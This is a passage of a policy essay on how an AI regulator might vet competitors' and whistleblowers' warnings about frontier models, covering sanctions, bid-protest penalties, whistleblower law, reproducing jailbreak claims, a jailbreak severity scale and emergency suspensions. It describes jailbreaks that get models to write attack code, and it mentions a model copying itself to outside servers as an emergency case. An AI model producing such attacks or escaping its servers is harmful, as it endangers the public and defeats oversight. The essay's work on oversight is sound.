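Fines and *fee-shifting*, which makes one side pay the other's legal costs, are imposed after a filing, so they don't stop officials from hearing a warning. They affect honest filers only through fear of being penalized. Vidal's handling of OpenSky shows how to use them without losing a valid challenge. She let the case against the patent continue with Intel in the lead, then dealt separately with OpenSky's conduct, which included an offer to sabotage its own case. According to the USPTO's lawyer, OpenSky proposed not to pay its expert for his deposition, so that he would not appear.

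In December 2023 Vidal ordered OpenSky to pay $413,264.15 of VLSI's legal fees, about 0.06% of the $675 million the jury had awarded for the patent that OpenSky challenged. In March 2024 she postponed payment until 45 days after the appeal ends, or longer if the Supreme Court gets involved (USPTO, 2024). A sanction this small and slow would hardly change the filing decision of a company that expected to gain millions from delay.

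OpenSky's appeal disputes the USPTO's power to sanction it, a problem any AI regulator would also face. Its arguments include that no statute clearly authorized the fee award and that *Noerr-Pennington* immunity protected its reasonable petition, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *OpenSky Industries, LLC v. VLSI Technology LLC*. The USPTO answers that the immunity does not stop a tribunal from punishing what a company does after it files, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenSky Reply Brief Argues USPTO Concedes Noerr-Pennington Flaw in Original Sanctions Ruling*. At the hearing, Judge Timothy Dyk asked whether the law protects a company that continues a sound case in order to extract money. Kass (2026), in *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga*, reported that the judges in a related appeal argued in May doubted they could review the sanctions at all. The court had not ruled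 on OpenSky's appeal by August 2026. Legislators could avoid part of this dispute by expressly authorizing the regulator to impose fines and fees for conduct specified in the statute.

After Vidal dismissed Patent Quality Assurance (PQA) from its challenge to another VLSI patent, PQA stopped taking part and argued that the office no longer had jurisdiction over it. RPX's *Vidal Reinstates Sanctioned PTAB Petitioners in VLSI IPRs* recounts that she reinstated PQA to prevent it from escaping sanctions this way. An authority should therefore decide on sanctions before dismissing a filer it wants to punish.

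A shell company can also lack the money to pay a fee award. In the VDPP case, the Federal Circuit upheld an award of more than $200,000 against both the company and its lawyer for repeatedly suing to force settlements, according to Clark Hill's *NPE Attorney Liable for Defendant's Attorney Fees* (2026). Holding lawyers liable gives them a reason to refuse such cases, because they have assets and a reputation to lose. It could also make them reluctant to represent a small watchdog with a sound but risky complaint.

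Congress has tried a narrower penalty for *bid protests*, in which a company challenges the award of a government contract. A prompt protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) normally puts the new contract on hold for up to 100 days. If the protester is the old contractor, it often keeps the work under a temporary extension during that time, so it can earn money from its own protest. Section 875 of the 2026 defense authorization act, signed on December 18, 2025 (McCarter & English, *Cracking the Kitchen Sink*), lets the Defense Department withhold up to 5% of what it pays such a contractor during the protest. The contractor forfeits the money only if the GAO dismisses the protest for lacking "any reasonable legal or factual basis" (Harrison 2026, *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*).

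This may not be enough to deter a baseless protest. Suppose the old contractor receives $30 million during the protest and keeps 10% of it, or $3 million, as profit. It can forfeit at most $1.5 million, so it still comes out $1.5 million ahead before legal costs. The House's first version of the bill would have removed this gain. It would have let officials take the profits from failed protests, according to *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*.

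Contractors can also avoid the penalty, which Pillsbury notes does not cover protests made directly to the agency or to the US Court of Federal Claims. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that the lawyer Stephen Bacon expects some clients to choose the court for that reason. An AI company could similarly choose whether to complain to California, New York, Illinois or the European Commission, so a fine in only one place might just move its complaints to another.

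Critics doubt that the penalty was needed. Bartolanzo and Dolman argue in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that it could discourage legitimate protests. When Congress earlier asked for a "loser pays" plan, the GAO pointed to gaps in the Defense Department's data (Venable, 2025). According to Crowell & Moring's *Govt Contracts Policies to Watch in 2026*, the GAO suggested recovering profits or fees from existing contractors only if Congress went ahead anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop* reports that the Pentagon still wants losers to pay, although protests have been falling. The department had six months to write the detailed rules, and a month before the deadline Harrison described them as work it still had to do. There is no evidence yet on whether the penalty deters anyone.

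### When AI writes the filings

The calculation at the start assumes that without a filter, officials would find all 8 valid warnings, but they can miss valid warnings when there are many bad filings. Suppose the staff can examine only 20 filings a year and choose them at random. They would find 1.6 valid warnings on average. With the filter, about 15 filings remain, and the staff can examine all of them and find 6 valid warnings. That is over four more than they would find without the filter, even though it screens out two valid warnings. This is a strong argument for filtering when an agency is short of staff.

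It is also an argument for hiring more staff. Reading the 85 filings that the filter stopped would cost about $4.2 million at $50,000 each and would recover two valid warnings, or $2.1 million per warning. That is cheap if either warning concerns a catastrophic danger. Even a small agency should read a random sample of what it rejects. If it read a fifth of these filings, it would have about a 36% chance each year of finding at least one valid warning, and after a few years it would know roughly how many its filter was rejecting.

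AI makes a flood of bad filings more likely, because a competitor can now produce a polished complaint in minutes. If bad filings rose tenfold to 920, the same filter would let through 92 of them along with the 6 valid ones. The staff could examine about a fifth of these and would find 1.2 valid warnings, fewer than they found without a filter before the increase. The filter would probably also get worse, since AI is good at meeting formal requirements such as a clear structure and a full list of sources.

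Filing requirements that screen filers through the effort of writing will lose most of their value because AI can do the writing. A named executive still risks prosecution for a false statement, and a company still risks a fine, even if AI wrote the filing. AI also can't easily make a nonexistent flaw appear when an official repeats the test. An agency could automatically run the tests attached to filings and start with the filings whose results it can reproduce. AI can help a university laboratory without lawyers prepare a complete filing, and limiting filings by length or style, or banning AI-written ones, would remove that benefit.

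### Lighter conditions for employees and researchers

A frontier developer can easily afford to meet all these conditions, and it may gain from the delay its filing causes. An employee or independent researcher usually gains nothing from the delay and may lose a job or access to the model by filing. The same conditions will therefore discourage many more valid warnings from employees and researchers than from competitors, and prevent much less abuse.

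California's SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. In a retaliation case, the burden of proof can shift to the developer. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds serious gaps. Any employee can report a violation of the law, but only employees responsible for critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The act doesn't protect contractors and outside evaluators, though they do much of the testing. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, but that takes time and money.

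LawAI also points out that the act is inconsistent, because an employee needs only good faith to use the developer's anonymous internal channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under that section of the act. Extending the good-faith standard to retaliation would fix this and make abuse only slightly easier.

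Competitors also need some protection from lawsuits over true warnings. A statute could shield a competitor from damages for any report that it had reasonable cause to believe. The shield should cover the report but not conduct such as demanding money to withdraw it, which is roughly the line the USPTO is defending in the OpenSky case. The conditions might then look like this:

| Condition | Competitor asking for a restriction | Competitor passing on information | Employee or independent researcher |
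|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | Yes | A signed statement is enough | No |
| Evidence that officials can test | Yes | If available | If available |
| Disclosure of interests | Yes | Yes | Brief and confidential |
| Notice to the developer | At the same time as the filing | At the same time as the filing | No |
| Possible penalty | For false statements and abuse of the process | For knowingly false statements | For knowingly false statements |

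A competitor could exploit the last column by having a friendly researcher or a former employee of the accused developer file its finding. Some independent filers, like the scientists who bet against Cassava's shares before challenging its drug trials, also have money at stake. The lighter conditions should therefore depend on whether someone would profit from the filing, not on their job title. A researcher working under contract to a competitor would have to meet the competitor's conditions, while an engineer who had recently joined a competitor could keep the lighter ones if the new employer had no part in the filing.

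## Safeguards that limit what a filing can do

An authority has less reason to reject weak or self-interested warnings if a warning cannot restrict anyone by itself. It can accept almost every filing, check the claim, and leave any order against the developer to an official who has seen the result. A competitor then cannot delay a rival just by filing, and officials can still consider a warning from an engineer who has incomplete information. The drawback is that a dangerous model may stay on sale while officials check the claim.

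The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, draws a related distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in a May issue brief. It warns that conflating them could produce rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. In the Fable 5 case a month later, the response came about a day after the report.

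### Why a stay should not be automatic

A prompt bid protest at the GAO triggers a 100-day hold that works much like an automatic stay. The agency that awarded the contract has 30 days to answer, and the protester then has 10 days to comment. The agency can override the hold, but a senior official must first find in writing that going ahead is in the country's best interests, or that urgent and compelling circumstances rule out waiting.

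In April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX to build a lunar lander for $2.9 billion. Two losing bidders, Blue Origin and Dynetics, protested, and NASA told SpaceX to stop work. The GAO rejected both protests after 95 days. Both companies had an honest reason to protest, since either might have won a share of the work, but a malicious protest would have stopped work for just as long.

Many protests have merit. In fiscal year 2024 the GAO upheld only 16% of the protests it decided, but protesters got some relief in 52% of cases, because agencies often correct a mistake without waiting for a ruling. The stay prevents the winner from finishing much of the work before the GAO can decide whether someone else deserved the contract.

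That reason is weaker for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers, since officials can still withdraw it later. A 100-day hold would also use up 55% of a six-month commercial life. The reason is stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Officials could justify a short hold before that kind of release, but an official should have to read the warning and order the hold.

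### When officials miss a deadline

If officials restrict a model and then run out of time, the restriction should lapse. If they run out of time while checking a warning, the warning should stay open and move to a more senior official, and the model should stay on sale. US merger review has a similar default, which in most cases lets companies complete a merger after 30 days unless the government asks for more information.

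Both sides could exploit these rules. Birch, the accused developer in the earlier examples, could refuse to give testers access until the time limit passed, so the clock should stop while it refuses. Its competitor Larch could hold back some evidence and produce it an hour before a restriction lapsed. Officials should not extend the restriction based on evidence Larch already had, but they would need to be able to issue a new one if that evidence revealed a new danger.

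Claims of severe danger need a first answer within hours and a decision within days. Complaints about paperwork should have no strict deadline, so that they don't pull staff away from more serious warnings the way petitions did at the FDA.

### A right of reply

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission opened a public database of complaints about dangerous products in 2011. A report must describe the product and the harm, and the filer must confirm that it is true as far as they know. The commission aims to send the report to the manufacturer within five business days, and withholds the filer's name unless the filer agrees to share it. It normally publishes the report ten business days after that, along with any comment the manufacturer wants published.

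A manufacturer that thinks a report is materially inaccurate can send evidence, which postpones publication by up to five more business days. If the commission agrees, it must correct the report, add to it or leave it out. It has seven business days to do the same for a report that is already online. If the commission hasn't decided in time, it publishes the report anyway. The database carries a notice that the commission doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

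A report in the database doesn't take the product off the market, though it can hurt sales. In 2011 a manufacturer sued to keep out a report linking its product to an infant's death. The next year a federal judge found the report materially inaccurate and barred the commission from publishing it.

Congress listed who may report, including consumers, health professionals and public agencies, and left out competitors. But the commission's rules count lawyers, investigators and engineers as consumers, so someone acting for a competitor could easily file a report. The database relies much more on the manufacturer's reply than on restricting who can report.

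An AI regulator could copy the notice, the reply and the correction, but not the publication, because a public report of a working attack would teach other people to use it. Unlike the maker of a toy or a pram, Birch could respond to the notice by quietly changing its model overnight, which would make an honest report look false. The notice should therefore come with an order to preserve the version the report describes and to give the testers access to it.

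### Keeping findings away from competitors

Testers will learn things about Birch that Larch would pay to know. The GAO uses protective orders to handle a similar problem. Lawyers and consultants can see a competitor's secret proposal only if they take no part in their client's competitive decisions, and they may not pass on what they learn. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs.

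An AI regulator should apply the same bar to contractors, and should tell Larch only whether the testers confirmed its claim. If Larch received the full results, it could use the regulator's testing to study Birch's model for free. Birch would need to see Larch's prompts to reply, but its testers should not be able to pass Larch's methods to their sales colleagues.

People who change jobs are harder to control. A tester who joins Larch will remember how Birch's safeguards work. A one-year ban on joining any developer would reduce this risk, but it would also deter many of the engineers a regulator needs to hire.

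### Repeating the test

Officials should ask someone independent to try to reproduce a technical claim before they act on it. Suppose Larch says a method of bypassing Birch's safeguards works 60% of the time. If that is true, the chance of ten attempts in a row failing is only about 1 in 9,500, so a laboratory that sees ten straight failures can reject the claim in an afternoon.

Rare flaws take much longer to reproduce. If a method works 2% of the time, the laboratory needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A few failed attempts prove little, so the testers should also examine the recordings of Larch's successful attempts. Some claims, such as an accusation that Birch lied about an audit, call for documents and interviews instead of a test.

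It also matters who supplies the laboratory's resources. After the June controls, Anthropic promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators and to provide significant computing power for government testing. This would help a testing centre with few resources, but officials could hardly call a test independent if Anthropic's staff and computers were used to judge a report about Anthropic or OpenAI.

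### Testing competitors' models too

Before restricting one model, officials should check whether other models have the same flaw. If they do, withdrawing only Birch's model sends its customers, including any attackers, to equally dangerous products. In June, Anthropic published its comparison only after the government had imposed the controls and agreed to lift them.

The nonprofit FAR.AI showed in July that an outsider can make such comparisons. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four companies' models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. An official who waited for competitors' complaints might have spent weeks investigating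 one of the better-protected models.

Running only Larch's prompts on every model would be unfair to Birch, because Larch may have spent weeks fitting them to Birch's safeguards. The prompts could fail on other models and make Birch look uniquely dangerous. Testers need to put similar effort into attacking each model, which is why the effort a successful attack takes is a useful measure. If every model fails, the right response may be an order to all the developers.

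### The jailbreak severity scale

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks on four criteria, in the framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A more detailed draft from Anthropic explains the scoring.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available models or tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts' work |
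| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

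The scorers add the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Scorers can raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they cannot lower it.

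A jailbreak's score depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's figures, Amazon's finding would score at or near CJS-0, because every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If officials had had such a scale in June, they could at least have asked both companies whether the technique gave attackers anything new.

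A competitor could still manipulate the score. If Larch leaked a jailbreak of Birch's model, the discoverability score would rise. The higher score would be correct, because a public technique is more dangerous, so the remedy is to penalize Larch for the leak. Under the first criterion, the most careless developer could lower everyone's scores. Suppose Larch releases a model with almost no safeguards that helps anyone attack a bank. A jailbreak that gets the same help from Birch's model would then score zero, because it adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

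The scale has moved forward since June, though slowly for the industry. SecurityBrief UK was describing the five-level draft by July 3. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a CVSS-style system. A broader industry body now backs the idea, but it is still a proposal. Anthropic's version covers only cybersecurity, so a report about biological weapons would need a different scale.

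### Should competitors write the scale?

The companies drafting the scale would be judged by it, and each could use it against the others. Anthropic published the criteria less than three weeks after a competitor's report led to the loss of its models, and the first criterion largely clears the company. That timing is a reason for care, but the criterion is sensible because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less dangerous.

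Competitors can also restrain each other. Amazon may report a flaw one month and defend its own model the next, so it has a reason to want a scale that is fair to both sides. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which weakens this restraint. It disappears where the companies want the same thing, and all of them would probably like low scores for their own flaws.

Gleave gives some evidence of that preference in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. He writes that developers listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release, so a stranger with the same finding would probably fare worse. A scale written by the developers therefore seems more likely to be too lenient than to be used as a weapon. Leniency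 would protect companies from malicious reports, but it would also make true ones easier to dismiss.

The government, rather than the companies, could write the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. Independent examiners would check the safeguards. However, the levels would rate models, not individual jailbreaks, so officials would still need a way to grade a competitor's report. Six months is also about one generation of models, so the levels could be out of date by the time they are set.

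A mixed arrangement looks more practical. The companies would propose criteria and submit evidence, a public body would decide what to adopt, and people who work for none of the companies would do the scoring. The companies could argue their case but could not pack the vote as the steel companies did in the electrical code dispute. The public body could test a draft scale by asking several scorers to rate old jailbreaks without knowing whose models were involved. If their ratings differed widely, the scale would not be ready for use in deciding whether a product stays on sale.

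### Choosing the smallest restriction

An *interim measure* doesn't have to remove the whole model. Officials could require a filter for one type of request, switch off a feature, or limit access to customers whose identity the developer has checked. In an invented example, suspending Birch's model costs Birch and its customers $12 million a day, while a filter costs them $0.6 million. If the reported flaw is real, it causes an expected $20 million of damage a day, and the filter would prevent 90% of that.

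A suspension is then better than doing nothing only if the report is at least 60% likely to be true, while the filter is worthwhile once that likelihood is just over 3%. With the filter available, a suspension is never worthwhile, because it would prevent at most another $2 million of damage a day at an extra cost of $11.4 million.

The greater the danger, the lower the probability at which officials should prefer suspension to the filter. If the expected damage were $200 million a day, they should prefer suspension once the report was 57% likely to be true. At $2 billion a day, they should prefer it at about 6%. Officials will never know these figures precisely, but they can usually tell whether the damage would be in the millions or the billions.

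American courts have rules for acting before hearing both sides. A federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without notice must describe the harm and explain why the other side wasn't heard. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees, and the restrained party can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. For a frontier model, 72 hours would be a better limit, and an official or judge who played no part in the order should hear the developer's objection within a day.

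Federal practice in 2026 offered developers much less. The White House decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether an order follows it. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The next developer cannot tell from that explanation what it would have to fix.

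### One report, false and true

Suppose a regulator has adopted all these rules and has a laboratory on call. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, Larch reports that a certain way of prompting Birch's new model made it write working attacks on power-grid software in 12 of 20 attempts. Larch swears to the report, attaches the prompts and sends Birch a copy.

The duty officer can't tell whether the report is true, so the officer takes the same steps either way. The officer sends the prompts to the laboratory, orders Birch to preserve the model version, and gives Birch until 2 p.m. to answer the urgent points, but leaves the model on sale.

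If the report is false:

- **Monday.** By 2 p.m. the laboratory has tried ten times and failed ten times. The officer imposes no restriction and asks Larch for its full test recordings.
- **Tuesday.** The recordings show that Larch's testers pasted finished attack code into the conversation and the model merely tidied it up. The laboratory finds that three other models, including Larch's, do the same.
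- **Wednesday.** The regulator closes the case and sends both companies a page of reasons. Investigators start to look at whether Larch left out the pasted code on purpose.

A few of Birch's engineers and lawyers have lost two days of work, but the company has not had to stop selling. Larch has spent $0.3 million on the filing and gained nothing from the regulator. Larch could still leak the report to frighten Birch's customers. If it does, the regulator should let Birch announce the laboratory's result immediately.

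If the report reveals an urgent danger:

- **Monday.** By 2 p.m. the method has worked in seven of ten attempts, and an expert confirms that the code would damage a real grid. Similar effort fails against three other models. Birch says a filter will take two days to build. At 5 p.m. a senior official switches off the model's programming features for 72 hours and gives written reasons.
- **Tuesday.** Birch argues before a second official that the order is too broad. The official upholds it because no narrower measure is ready.
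- **Wednesday.** Birch delivers the filter in the evening, and the laboratory tests it overnight.
- **Thursday.** The filter has stopped 198 of 200 attempts. The features return at noon, five hours before the order would have expired.

If those features earn Birch $6 million a day, it loses about $17 million. Larch may gain some of Birch's customers, which these rules entitle it to do because its warning was true.

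### Who pays for a mistake

The weakness of this design is that it also delays action on true reports. In this case, the model kept helping attackers for eight hours while officials checked the report. If the flaw caused an expected $200 million of damage a day, that delay cost the public about $67 million.

Officials could instead switch off the features at 9 a.m. and check the report afterwards. Each false report would cost Birch five hours of sales, or $1.25 million. Even if nine in ten such reports were false, the nine would cost about $11 million, far less than the damage prevented by acting early on the true one. These figures favor acting before checking, even though that is unfair to Birch when a report is false.

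But an automatic pause would change who files. In the earlier calculation, one filing in five caused a delay, and a filer lost money if the delay was shorter than 18 hours. If every alarming report caused a pause, the break-even point would fall to 3.6 hours, so Larch could profit from a five-hour pause of Birch's whole model. If the pause covered only features that brought in 60% of the business, it would have to last six hours for Larch to break even. A narrow pause is therefore much safer than a full one, but only if the laboratory finishes on time.

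Mistakes also hurt people outside the dispute. In *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, Stan (2026) reported that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the June controls. They argued that the ban took a tool away from people who protect computer systems while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its own model. They wanted the tool back, so they had a reason to stress its value, but restricting a widely used model clearly hurts its users as well as its developer.

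The government could compensate a developer when a restriction turns out to have been unjustified and the filer was honest. The public receives the protection, so there is a fair case for it to share the cost. But officials who must find $30 million in their own budget might hesitate when they ought to act. Paying from a separate fund would reduce that pressure.

### The emergency power

Officials still need the power to suspend a model before anyone has reproduced the claim. A laboratory can't safely test whether instructions for a new pathogen work by making the pathogen. If a model is copying itself to outside servers or attacking a hospital, the harm may be irreversible within hours. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, but a voluntary promise is not enough if the developer disputes the severity or doesn't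 respond.

Officials should be able to use the power only in response to a plausible and specific report of severe harm that they could not undo later. A named senior official should sign the order and give the developer written reasons the same day, withholding only details that would help an attacker. The source of the report should affect how closely officials check it for mistakes, but a competitor's report must be able to trigger the power, because a competitor may be the only one who has seen the danger. After 72 hours, the official should have to either let the model return or sign a new order explaining what the testers have found since the first order.
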